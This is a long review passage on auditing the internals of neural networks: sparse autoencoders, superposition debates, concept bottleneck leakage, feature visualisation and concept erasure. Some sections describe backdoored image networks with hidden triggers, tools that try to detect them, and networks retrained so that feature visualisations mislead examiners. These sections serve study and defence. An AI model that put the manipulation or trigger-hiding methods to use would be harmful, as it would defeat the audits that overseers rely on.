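Completeness is even harder to establish. The standard test replaces a layer's activations with a version rebuilt from the listed concepts, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much worse the network performs. How good the result looks depends heavily on the scale. Suppose a language model has a prediction error of 2.0. Setting a layer to zero raises the error to 10.0, while using the rebuilt activations raises it to only 2.4. The concepts have then "recovered" 95% of the difference, even though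 an error of 2.4 might be typical of a far weaker model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually cut a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Image researchers often report lost accuracy, which is easier to interpret but may barely change when the list omits a concept that matters in only a few pictures.

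### The neuron for cats and cars

Concepts would be easiest to list if each neuron represented one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to only one visual feature, such as the colour red. Real networks seemed messier. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that researchers found this neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and called this polysemanticity.

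If a neuron responds to both cat faces and cars, but the ten pictures that activate it most are all cats, an overseer will probably label it "cat face". The label will be wrong whenever a car activates the neuron. Switching the neuron off to remove one concept would also damage the other.

According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition, the sharing of units by unrelated concepts, is only one possible explanation for it. Superposition is possible because a layer of 512 units has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles but far more at nearly right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with one another. If two concept vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, a concept present at strength 3 adds a false reading of 0.3 to the other.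 The network can remove an error that small by subtracting a constant. But if 30 such concepts are present at once, with overlaps of random sign, the errors typically add up to about 1.6, more than half the size of a real signal. Superposition should therefore work best for concepts that rarely appear together, so cats and car fronts seem like a good pair to share a neuron.

If superposition is common, reading neurons one at a time is the wrong approach, and researchers first need to separate the mixed concepts, for example with a sparse autoencoder. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable. This is consistent with the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues, because neurons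 can match concepts better than arbitrary blends do and still match them worse than directions chosen to fit the data.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He calls the piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Cammarata is a researcher at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, and he helped find the evidence he now rejects.

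As part of his argument, Cammarata reinterprets the old examples. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Another example came from a circuit, a set of connected neurons, that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. In it, a car feature in one layer appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could read it back out, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also writes that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one.

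His other evidence is a retrained network. When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost none of its neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and says weak interpretability tools made the neurons even harder to understand. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements developed since then to help deep layers learn. In this version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

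Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a better test of superposition. If superposition made neurons mix unrelated things, smaller versions should have more of these mixed neurons, because they have less room for separate concepts. He found they had coarser concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one would have separate neurons for specific cars. He reports that the network was broadly legible at every size.

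These results seriously challenge the usual account of InceptionV1, though there is room to doubt how people decide that a neuron is legible. Someone who looks for a shared property in cats and car fronts will usually find one. "V shape" is a good explanation if the neuron also responds to Vs with no cat or car in them, and ignores cats photographed from angles that hide the V. Cammarata warns that his percentages for language models depend on where he sets the threshold for "one thing" and how far he looks into a neuron's weaker activations.

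People also use different criteria to decide whether a neuron has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five in current use: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller parts. A V-shape neuron would meet the short-description criterion, but many people would say its inputs aren't coherent because they would see a mix of cats and cars. Whichever criterion they prefer, switching the neuron off would still affect how the network processes both animals and vehicles.

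The retraining result is also of limited use for auditing an existing model. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were again hard to interpret, although he found that even the least legible neurons had mostly expanded to cover related concepts in a reasonable way. The melanoma classifier with the ruler unit is a VGG-16, a design from the same year as InceptionV1, so an auditor can't assume that its neurons are legible just because those in a newer design are. The result is more useful to a developer choosing an architecture, because the newer design's legibility seems to have come without extra neurons or data.

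The essay drew a lot of praise and some sharp criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which also draws on MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that it will give the public an unrealistic idea of the field, since he estimates that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

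"Hunch" seems too harsh a word for the image results, which rest on trained networks that other people can inspect. It better describes the step from those results to the largest language models. Hilton's objection is about completeness. Every neuron in a network could have a clear description without anyone understanding how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to want replications by people outside Goodfire.

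### Related evidence from language models

Most of the follow-up work has been on language models, where researchers can test neurons by what they contribute to the next word. For *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the model's output, as part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

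One of their examples shows why it matters to distinguish a neuron's triggers from its effects. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The triggers, software and scripture, seem unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, but the effect is the same each time. However, the 1% figure counts only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so a neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times.

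Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can read the fact even though no single neuron holds it. But an overseer will rarely be able to predict what an edit to the model will do from a single neuron's label.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more cautiously worded than the essay and acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each piece of text to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to tell passages that activate a neuron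 from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that such results depend on which texts the researchers used.

The remaining 7.8% can still be a lot of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000 for each token, or piece of text. Even if every label were perfect, nobody could read 286,000 of them to check one token. Someone would have to summarise the labels and then test whether the summary was faithful.

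The two positions on superposition may also each be partly right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared vector that a language model's layers read from and write to, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If the same holds for modern vision models built on this design, examiners might interpret neurons directly but would still need a method like a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream.

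### Tests of sparse autoencoders in 2026

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in language models, ordinary neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as the entries of a sparse autoencoder. That removes one of the advantages researchers had expected from training the autoencoder, which is a second network. In several 2026 tests on vision models, the entries did not match human concepts very well.

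Klotz and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained four types of autoencoder on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. They then compared the entries with human labels for features such as breast pattern in bird photographs and for objects in everyday scenes.

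For each label, the program looks for the entry, or group of up to three entries, that best predicts it. The score, called F₁, combines precision, the share of pictures activating the entries that have the label, with recall, the share of labelled pictures that activate them:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 80 pictures show a striped belly, and an entry is active on 50 pictures, 40 of which show one. The entry's precision is 0.8 (40/50), its recall is 0.5 (40/80) and its F₁ is about 0.62. Groups of entries consistently did better than single entries, which suggests that autoencoders often split a concept between entries, for example one for stripes and one for bellies.

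An entry could also match "striped belly" by responding to the type of branch that striped birds tend to sit on. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property, such as a bird whose breast changes from plain to spotted, and removed the failed edits by hand. If the entries for "spotted" switch on in a net 60 of 100 pairs and the entries for "plain" switch off in a net 50, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2.

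They ran the same measurements on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. Their score for edited pictures fell to almost zero in both cases, as it should. Some established measures failed this check. One, meant to show whether each entry has a single meaning, gave trained autoencoders and random ones nearly the same score, and another scored the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones. Earlier claims that rest on those measures alone now look doubtful.

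Even with the better measures, every autoencoder scored well below an ordinary probe trained on the human labels. The vision model's output therefore contained the information, but the autoencoders recovered only part of it as separate dictionary entries. This gap matters to an auditor, although the comparison somewhat favours the probe because it learns from the labels. A low match could also mean that the vision model uses categories that people haven't labelled.

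Bigger dictionaries didn't reliably help. For TopK, a common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better up to 2,048 entries, but their response to the edited pictures peaked early and then got sharply worse. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. An auditor who picked the dictionary with the best matching score could get entries that correlate with a concept in photographs but don't respond properly when the concept changes. The edits show that changing a picture changes an entry, but neither test shows whether a classifier uses the concept. Researchers would still have to switch the entry off and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

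Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that a network stores human-understandable concepts as directions that it adds together. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption in 27 combinations of three autoencoder types, three vision models and three image collections. The autoencoders rebuilt the models' activations well in every combination, accounting for 89–99% of the variation.

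To test whether the entries made sense, Chiaburu and colleagues divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches and had a model write a caption for each patch. They gave a language model the captions and activation levels for five pictures that strongly activate an entry, and had it name the likely concept. They then gave it captions from ten new pictures, half chosen at random, and had it use that concept to predict the entry's activation in every patch. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

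The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The lowest came from an autoencoder that rebuilt 95% of the variation, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee understandable concepts. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one set-up, the score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, which suggests that the method picks up something real. But the captions lose visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues accept that a low score may partly reflect a poor caption. The language model's scores for 14 pictures had a correlation of 0.62 with those of survey participants, but with so few pictures the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The survey also covered only two entries, "branches" and "water", which are easier to put into words than most.

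The measures researchers use to judge autoencoders also mostly did not agree with one another. Two designed to measure interpretability directly showed no clear correlation with each other. A claim that a sparse autoencoder is "highly interpretable" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure was used and whether an untrained autoencoder would have scored lower.

Reliability is another problem. A useful "ruler" entry should respond to the same ruler in a slightly different photograph. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the equivalent in language models by rewording texts without changing their meaning and checking whether the same entries stayed active. It used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k entries with the highest scores. As the autoencoders were scaled up on GPT-2, an older language model, the chance that a rare entry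 stayed active after rewording fell from 65.0% to 58.5%. For common entries, it fell from 99.8% to 95.6%.

The main cause was the number of entries the autoencoder keeps, k. Suppose k is 2 and three entries score 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. A tiny change in the input can swap the last two, so an entry vanishes from the explanation although its score barely moved. With larger k, more entries sit close to the cut-off. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of rare entries by 14.8 percentage points on average, even as reconstruction improved. Huang and colleagues recovered 8.8 points with a training method that penalizes such swaps. The exact numbers may not hold for image models, but the cut-off works the same way there, and an auditor would especially want to keep rare concepts such as a spurious cue that appears in 2% of photographs.

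### Information leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models appear to avoid the problem of whether the network uses the concepts, because their answers depend on the picture only through the concept scores. But a score is usually a decimal number, and it can carry information unrelated to the concept it is named after. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a bottleneck scores photographs for the presence of a ruler. Photographs without one score 0.02 if the lesion is benign and 0.04 if it is malignant. A person would read both scores as "no ruler". But if the final layer multiplies the score by 100, the difference adds 2 to the melanoma score, enough to raise a probability of 27% to 73%. The explanation would then list a ruler as a reason for the diagnosis, even though the photograph doesn't contain one. This can happen whenever developers train the concept scores and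 the final answer together, because the training rewards any encoding that improves the answer. It can also happen without joint training, because features connected to the lesion may slightly change the ruler score.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage and found that the obvious remedies didn't fully remove it. Leakage also explains why a bottleneck with enough concepts can perform well even when the concepts are random words. With hundreds of concept scores, the final layer can reconstruct most of the original activations, whatever the concepts are called.

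The problem affects corrections too. When a person set the score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to zero in the model by De Santis and colleagues, the diagnosis became correct. This shows that the score caused the mistake, but the score may not have been measuring nests, and setting it to zero may have removed other information too.

Later researchers have mostly limited leakage by restricting the information that scores can carry. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used yes-or-no scores, which have no decimals that could carry extra information. To make up for the lost accuracy, they let the concept predictions depend on one another and added a separate channel for information that the concepts miss. The channel isn't readable, but an overseer can see how much of the answer bypasses the concepts. Srivastava and colleagues,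 and later De Santis and colleagues, limited the number of concepts that can contribute to each answer. This makes leakage harder and the explanation shorter, but five scores can still leak information, and preventing leakage may partly explain the skin-lesion model's lower accuracy.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

People also study neurons with feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen neuron's activation. The result is often a dreamlike image, such as a swirl of fur and ears, that seems to show what the neuron responds to.

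But this process passes through images unlike any photograph, and a network can behave differently on them. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues gave an image network a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from the visualisation process. The unit behaved as before on photographs, but on the artificial images the circuit steered the process towards a picture the researchers had chosen. Someone who checked only the visualisation would have seen a convincing image unrelated to what the unit normally does.

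An examiner with access to the weights might notice an extra circuit. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) showed that retraining can have a similar effect without changing the network's architecture, which would be much harder to spot.

Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks process visualisations very differently from natural images, so the method can mislead even when nobody intends it to. They also proved that a visualisation can guarantee an understanding of a unit only if the unit's behaviour is very simple, for example if the examiner already knows it is linear.

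As a precaution, an examiner can compare the visualisation with real photographs that strongly activate the unit, and distrust the visualisation if they have nothing in common. LINE avoids part of the problem by testing a unit on realistic generated pictures of a named concept, which are closer to the network's usual inputs. Neither check shows how the unit affects the network's answer, so the examiner would still want to switch the unit off and see whether the answer changes.

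## Has concept analysis exposed and corrected faults in image models?

An auditor can find a real fault using an incomplete concept description. Researchers have used concept analysis to expose faults in image models, but they usually had reason to suspect the fault already, and tests of the model's outputs could have confirmed most of these faults. They have found unexpected faults less often, and attempts to correct a fault by removing the associated concept have had mixed results.

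### How a good score can hide a fault

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of vehicles by type and relies on each type's usual surroundings, such as water for boats and rails for trains. Of 1,000 test images, 950 show the usual surroundings, and the classifier gets 98% of them right, or 931. The other 50 show unusual scenes, such as a boat on a trailer, and it gets only 30% of them right, or 15. The overall accuracy is

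(931 + 15) ÷ 1,000 = 94.6%

This looks good, but if half the photographs in everyday use showed unusual scenes, accuracy would fall to 64%.

A concept audit could reveal the problem without any pictures of boats on land. The auditor would list the concepts that contribute most to the "boat" score and find water near the top. They would then hold the water concept at its average level and check whether the classifier still recognised ordinary boats.

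A simple subgroup test would compare accuracy on images with usual surroundings (98%) and unusual ones (30%). It needs no access to the network, but someone has to suspect that surroundings affect accuracy, label all 1,000 images as usual or unusual, and have enough unusual ones. With 50 unusual images, the true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%, which is precise enough to show a serious fault. With only two or three, the test would show very little.

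The auditor might also get the idea by looking through the classifier's mistakes. Of its 54 mistakes, 35 (65%) are on unusual scenes, which make up only 5% of the test set. Many people would notice how many of these show boats on trailers. The advantage of concept analysis is therefore clearest when the test set contains few or no unusual scenes, because the fault then causes hardly any mistakes to look at.

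### The horse and the watermark

The best-known real case is similar, although heat maps exposed it rather than concept analysis. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright watermark near the bottom, and the classifier relied on it to recognise horses. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers and participants had missed the watermarks for years.

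The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture with hand-designed features. Its average precision on horses, a measure of how well it ranked horse pictures above others, was 80.5%. A deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues adapted to the same task scored 81.6%, so it was almost impossible to tell from the scores that the two models worked differently. But the heat maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network and the corner with the watermark for the older model.

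When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark from a horse picture, the older model no longer classified it as a horse. When they added one to a picture of a sports car, the model's classification changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the watermark had almost no effect on the deep network. These tests did not require access to the models' internals, but nobody had thought of the watermark until the heat maps highlighted it.

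Researchers call this kind of model a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions.

The same researchers made a less famous find that is better evidence about unsuspected faults. They wrote a program that groups the heat maps for a class by similarity, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of hundreds of maps. In the deep network, one group of aeroplane pictures had heat maps that highlighted the edges. The software had made these pictures square by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heat maps for all 20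 classes by eye and missed this. A developer could have tested the padding from outputs alone, but few would have thought to.

### Finds in later networks

Concept analysis has turned up unsuspected cues too. Dreyer and colleagues, whose melanoma audit found the ruler unit, also examined a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection with 1,000 classes. For the class "ox", they automatically matched units to a list of expected concepts, such as horns. Some units that mattered to the class matched nothing on the list, so the researchers inspected them by hand. These units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear with oxen in the training photographs. (The paper gives the same unit number, 179, for "Indian person" and for "long fur", so at least one of those labels needs checking.)

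To test how much the surroundings mattered, the researchers generated pictures without an ox that contained one or more of three cues: an Indian person, a palm tree and a cart. They measured the AUC, the chance that a real ox picture gets a higher "ox" score than a generated one. With only one cue, the AUC was above 0.98, so a palm tree alone rarely fooled the network. With all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The fault is real but fairly mild, which the list of concepts alone wouldn't have shown.

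Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 other classes and found that in every one, some important units responded to background or spurious features, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". The steel drum case could be a fairness problem, but snow is reasonable evidence for a shovel. If every class gets flagged, an auditor still has to measure which cues cause errors, and can do that by testing the network on generated pictures, which requires only its outputs.

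Methods without access to a model's internals can also suggest what to test. Without using the training data or activations, *UNBOX* (2026) collects generated images that a classifier confidently assigns to a class, along with words that describe them. In one example, a classifier associates "space bar" with typing at a keyboard. If UNBOX's description of a class doesn't match the class name, either the classifier is biased or the description is wrong, and an auditor would need a separate test to tell which.

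In medicine, the clearest finds are faults people already suspected, such as reliance on rulers in skin photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray. Hospitals usually record the scanner, so a subgroup test could check for this. More generally, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, note that interpretability tools have uncovered previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases.

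Concept analysis can also suggest why a model misclassified a particular picture. Kowal and colleagues applied their Visual Concept Connectome to a photograph of a church that a network had classified as a vault. They divided the picture into regions and checked whether each region's activations were closer to the network's concepts for "church" or for "vault". The door matched a church concept, but from the second of the four layers onwards, several regions around it, especially the cement door frame, matched vault concepts. The picture also lacked the sky and columns that the network associates with churches. In another example, a network classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, apparently because of its collapsible hood.

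These explanations are plausible, but Kowal and colleagues say only that the mismatched regions may have caused the errors. They did not switch off the vault concepts to see whether the answer changed. Painting over the door frame would be an easy check that needs only the model's outputs. In both cases the error was already known, and explaining a known error is easier than finding an unknown one.

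### Planted cues

When researchers find one cue in a real network, they don't know how many others they missed. They can better judge a method's reliability by planting a fault and checking whether the method finds it.

Adebayo and colleagues did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had come to rely on the cue, they added the cue to new images and calculated

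spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class ÷ images the model had assigned to other classes

If a model assigns 200 X-rays to classes other than the tag's, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to the tag's class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue.

They then gave TCAV examples of the tag or the stripes, and it correctly showed that the faulty models relied on them. It was less reliable for the blur, even when they tested for it directly. They also simulated an auditor who doesn't know about the cue by comparing the TCAV scores of faulty and normal models on ordinary concepts only, and found no statistically significant difference. So an auditor who tested only medical concepts would have had no reason to reject the faulty model.

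This result is not very surprising, because TCAV tests only the concepts someone gives it. The experiment did not include methods that discover concepts, such as ACE or a sparse autoencoder, which might have found the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. Like the study by Adebayo and colleagues, it compares faulty models with normal ones, but an auditor rarely has a normal version of the model.

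When the auditor already suspects a cue, the spurious score, a simple method that uses only the model's answers, did better than the explanations. It identified reliance on all three cues, including the blur. It is also harder to misread. Heat maps often highlighted the tag in normal models that did not rely on it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms in these experiments, but it can still give them. Gupta and Narayanan describe a dataset in which vertical lines are always red and horizontal lines always green. A model that has learned only the direction of the lines can still get a high TCAV score for colour, because the two always occur together. Changing the colour while keeping the direction the same would show whether the model relies on colour.

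### Hidden triggers

Casper and colleagues set a harder test in their 2023 benchmark. They retrained an ImageNet network so that 12 triggers would each cause a specific wrong answer. Some triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji, and some were styles applied to the whole picture, such as jellybeans or wood grain. Others were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network answer "cicada". The retraining lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would give little sign of the triggers.

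The researchers tested nine tools that generate or assemble pictures to show what leads a model to predict a class. For each trigger, people saw a tool's pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people chose correctly no more than half the time with any single tool, and none of the tools worked for the style triggers.

Tools that visualised individual neurons inside the network did worse than tools that visualised the output for the affected class. To choose the inner neurons, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and kept the ten that raised the class score most. They think visualising these neurons worked poorly because the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and because many of the ten had little to do with the trigger.

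In a separate test, researchers gave 16 heat-map tools images containing a patch trigger. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector.

The best evidence that concept vectors can find an unknown cue comes from a follow-up contest. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes how entrants tried to name four secret triggers in the same network: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

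| Entry | How it searches | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Makes concept vectors from words and tests the network's sensitivity to them | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to make patches that fool the network | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Builds a likely trigger, describes it in words and redraws it more clearly | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Builds pictures that strongly produce the affected class | 3 of 4 |
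| SNAFUE | Searches natural images for patches that fool the network | 1 of 4 |

TextCAVs is a version of TCAV that needs no example pictures. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to convert a word into a vector in the network's activation space. A language model supplied the words to try. The program ranked them by how much more sensitive the tampered network was to each word than the original was.

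The comparison with the original network matters a lot. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the "punching bag" class has a sensitivity to "boxing glove" of 1.5 in the tampered network and 1.4 in the original, and a sensitivity to "potted plant" of 0.9 in the tampered network and 0.2 in the original. Boxing gloves have the highest sensitivity, but potted plants rank first because their difference is larger (0.7 against 0.1). Without the original network, the auditor would see boxing gloves first, which seem reasonable for a punching bag.

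An auditor who suspects that someone has tampered with a public model may have a clean copy to compare it with. There is no clean copy for a fault like the ruler, because the network learned it during its original training. Without a clean copy, a person could go through the list of words by hand and discard the ones they would expect, but the contest didn't show how well that works. The entrants also had the advantage of knowing which wrong answer each trigger produced.

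RFLA-Gen2 identified all four triggers without using concepts and set a new record on the 12 known triggers. It too uses a clean network for comparison, and training its generator normally requires gradients from the network under test, so it isn't purely external. But it suggests that an auditor can get the same result by searching for pictures that change the network's answer, without working out what the network's internal directions mean.

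Style triggers remained very hard to find. The US government's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that FEUD, designed mainly for patches, struggled with other triggers, particularly styles. Like a style, the blur that TCAV missed affected a large part of the picture. The reddish tint of some skin photographs and the traces that a particular scanner leaves on an X-ray could do the same, so this weakness may matter in medicine.

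Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trigger tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer, so success on their benchmark may overstate how well a tool would work in practice.

### Correcting a fault through its concept

De Santis and colleagues changed a concept score in their concept bottleneck model for skin lesions, which corrected the diagnosis for only one picture. This seems to be the simplest kind of correction, but to fix the model, a developer has to stop it using the concept for every picture.

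*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) exposes and corrects faults by having people mark the concepts that a model shouldn't use, so that developers can remove them and retrain it. A typical example is snow in a model that recognises wolves. One of the paper's two models presents concepts as sets of image patches, and the other presents them as words. The researchers had added some possibly spurious words to the second model's concepts, so its users could recognise a bad concept from a prepared list, which is easier than discovering one.

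Removing the concept isn't enough if the training pictures stay the same. Suppose snow adds 2.0 to the wolf score and pine trees add 0.3. If the developer deletes snow and retrains the model on the same pictures, most of the wolves are still standing in snow, and the model can get much of the same information from pine trees. Their contribution might rise to 1.5. Snow no longer appears in the explanation, but the model may still classify a husky in a snowy forest as a wolf. To avoid this, the developer has to change the training data, for example by adding pictures of wolves on grass, or change how the model learns from it.

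Dreyer and colleagues had a similar problem. After they removed 40 units, their melanoma classifier was still highly sensitive to artefacts, but its accuracy on clean melanoma images rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, so the repair could easily have looked successful. Retraining worked better. A developer who already suspected that rulers were a problem could retrain the model without looking inside the network, although the labelled units helped the researchers find which training photographs contained artefacts.

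A correction therefore needs to be tested on images where the cue no longer predicts the answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on unrelated photographic backgrounds and adds a cue that matches the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the test images, the cue matches only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. This test needs only the model's outputs, and a model that still relies on the cue will do badly on it however sensible its explanations look.

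### Erasing concepts from image generators

Developers also try to remove concepts, such as nudity or a copyrighted character, from text-to-image generators by editing the generators' weights. This is called concept erasure. The usual test is to ask for the concept and check that it doesn't appear.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the generator's activations could bring back an erased concept. They studied six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open generator. For each concept, they used pairs of prompts that differed in one thing, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original generator, then looked for entries whose responses to "cat" and "dog" differed much less after the erasure than before.

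For example, suppose an entry's average activation is 2.0 higher for "cat" than for "dog" in the original generator, and the difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its consistency is 2.0 ÷ 0.5 = 4. If the difference falls to 0.2 after the erasure, 90% of it has gone, and the entry scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If the difference falls only to 1.8, the entry scores 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The audit kept the ten highest-scoring entries at each of three places in the network, combined them into a direction d, and added it to the edited generator's activations h at every step:

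h′ = h + αd

Here α sets the strength. The prompts and the edited weights stayed the same.

Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough usable examples for the test. The concept came back in 40 of those 67, meaning an automatic detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than when the researchers added a random direction. It came back in 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted content.

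The figure of 40 is probably too high. The researchers used two rules for choosing where to add the direction, which succeeded in 22 and 37 combinations, and they counted a combination as a success if either rule worked. They had also seen results on the same test scenes while developing the method. When they fixed the method in advance and generated new pictures for one combination, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 (15%), against none of 48 with a random direction. The effect is real, but the earlier test had given 76% for the same concept and erasure method. On a newer generator, the result was 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, a difference that could easily be chance.

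People judged the cat pictures more favourably. Raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in ten of 20 sampled pictures, compared with one of 20 for the random direction. Elsewhere, the detector sometimes responded to cat fur when there was no cat.

It is also unclear whether the audit finds something that the erasure left behind. The direction comes from the original generator and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues accept that the added direction may be supplying the missing information. Their results show that the edited generator can still draw a cat if someone with access to its activations adds the direction to them, but not how much the generator had retained.

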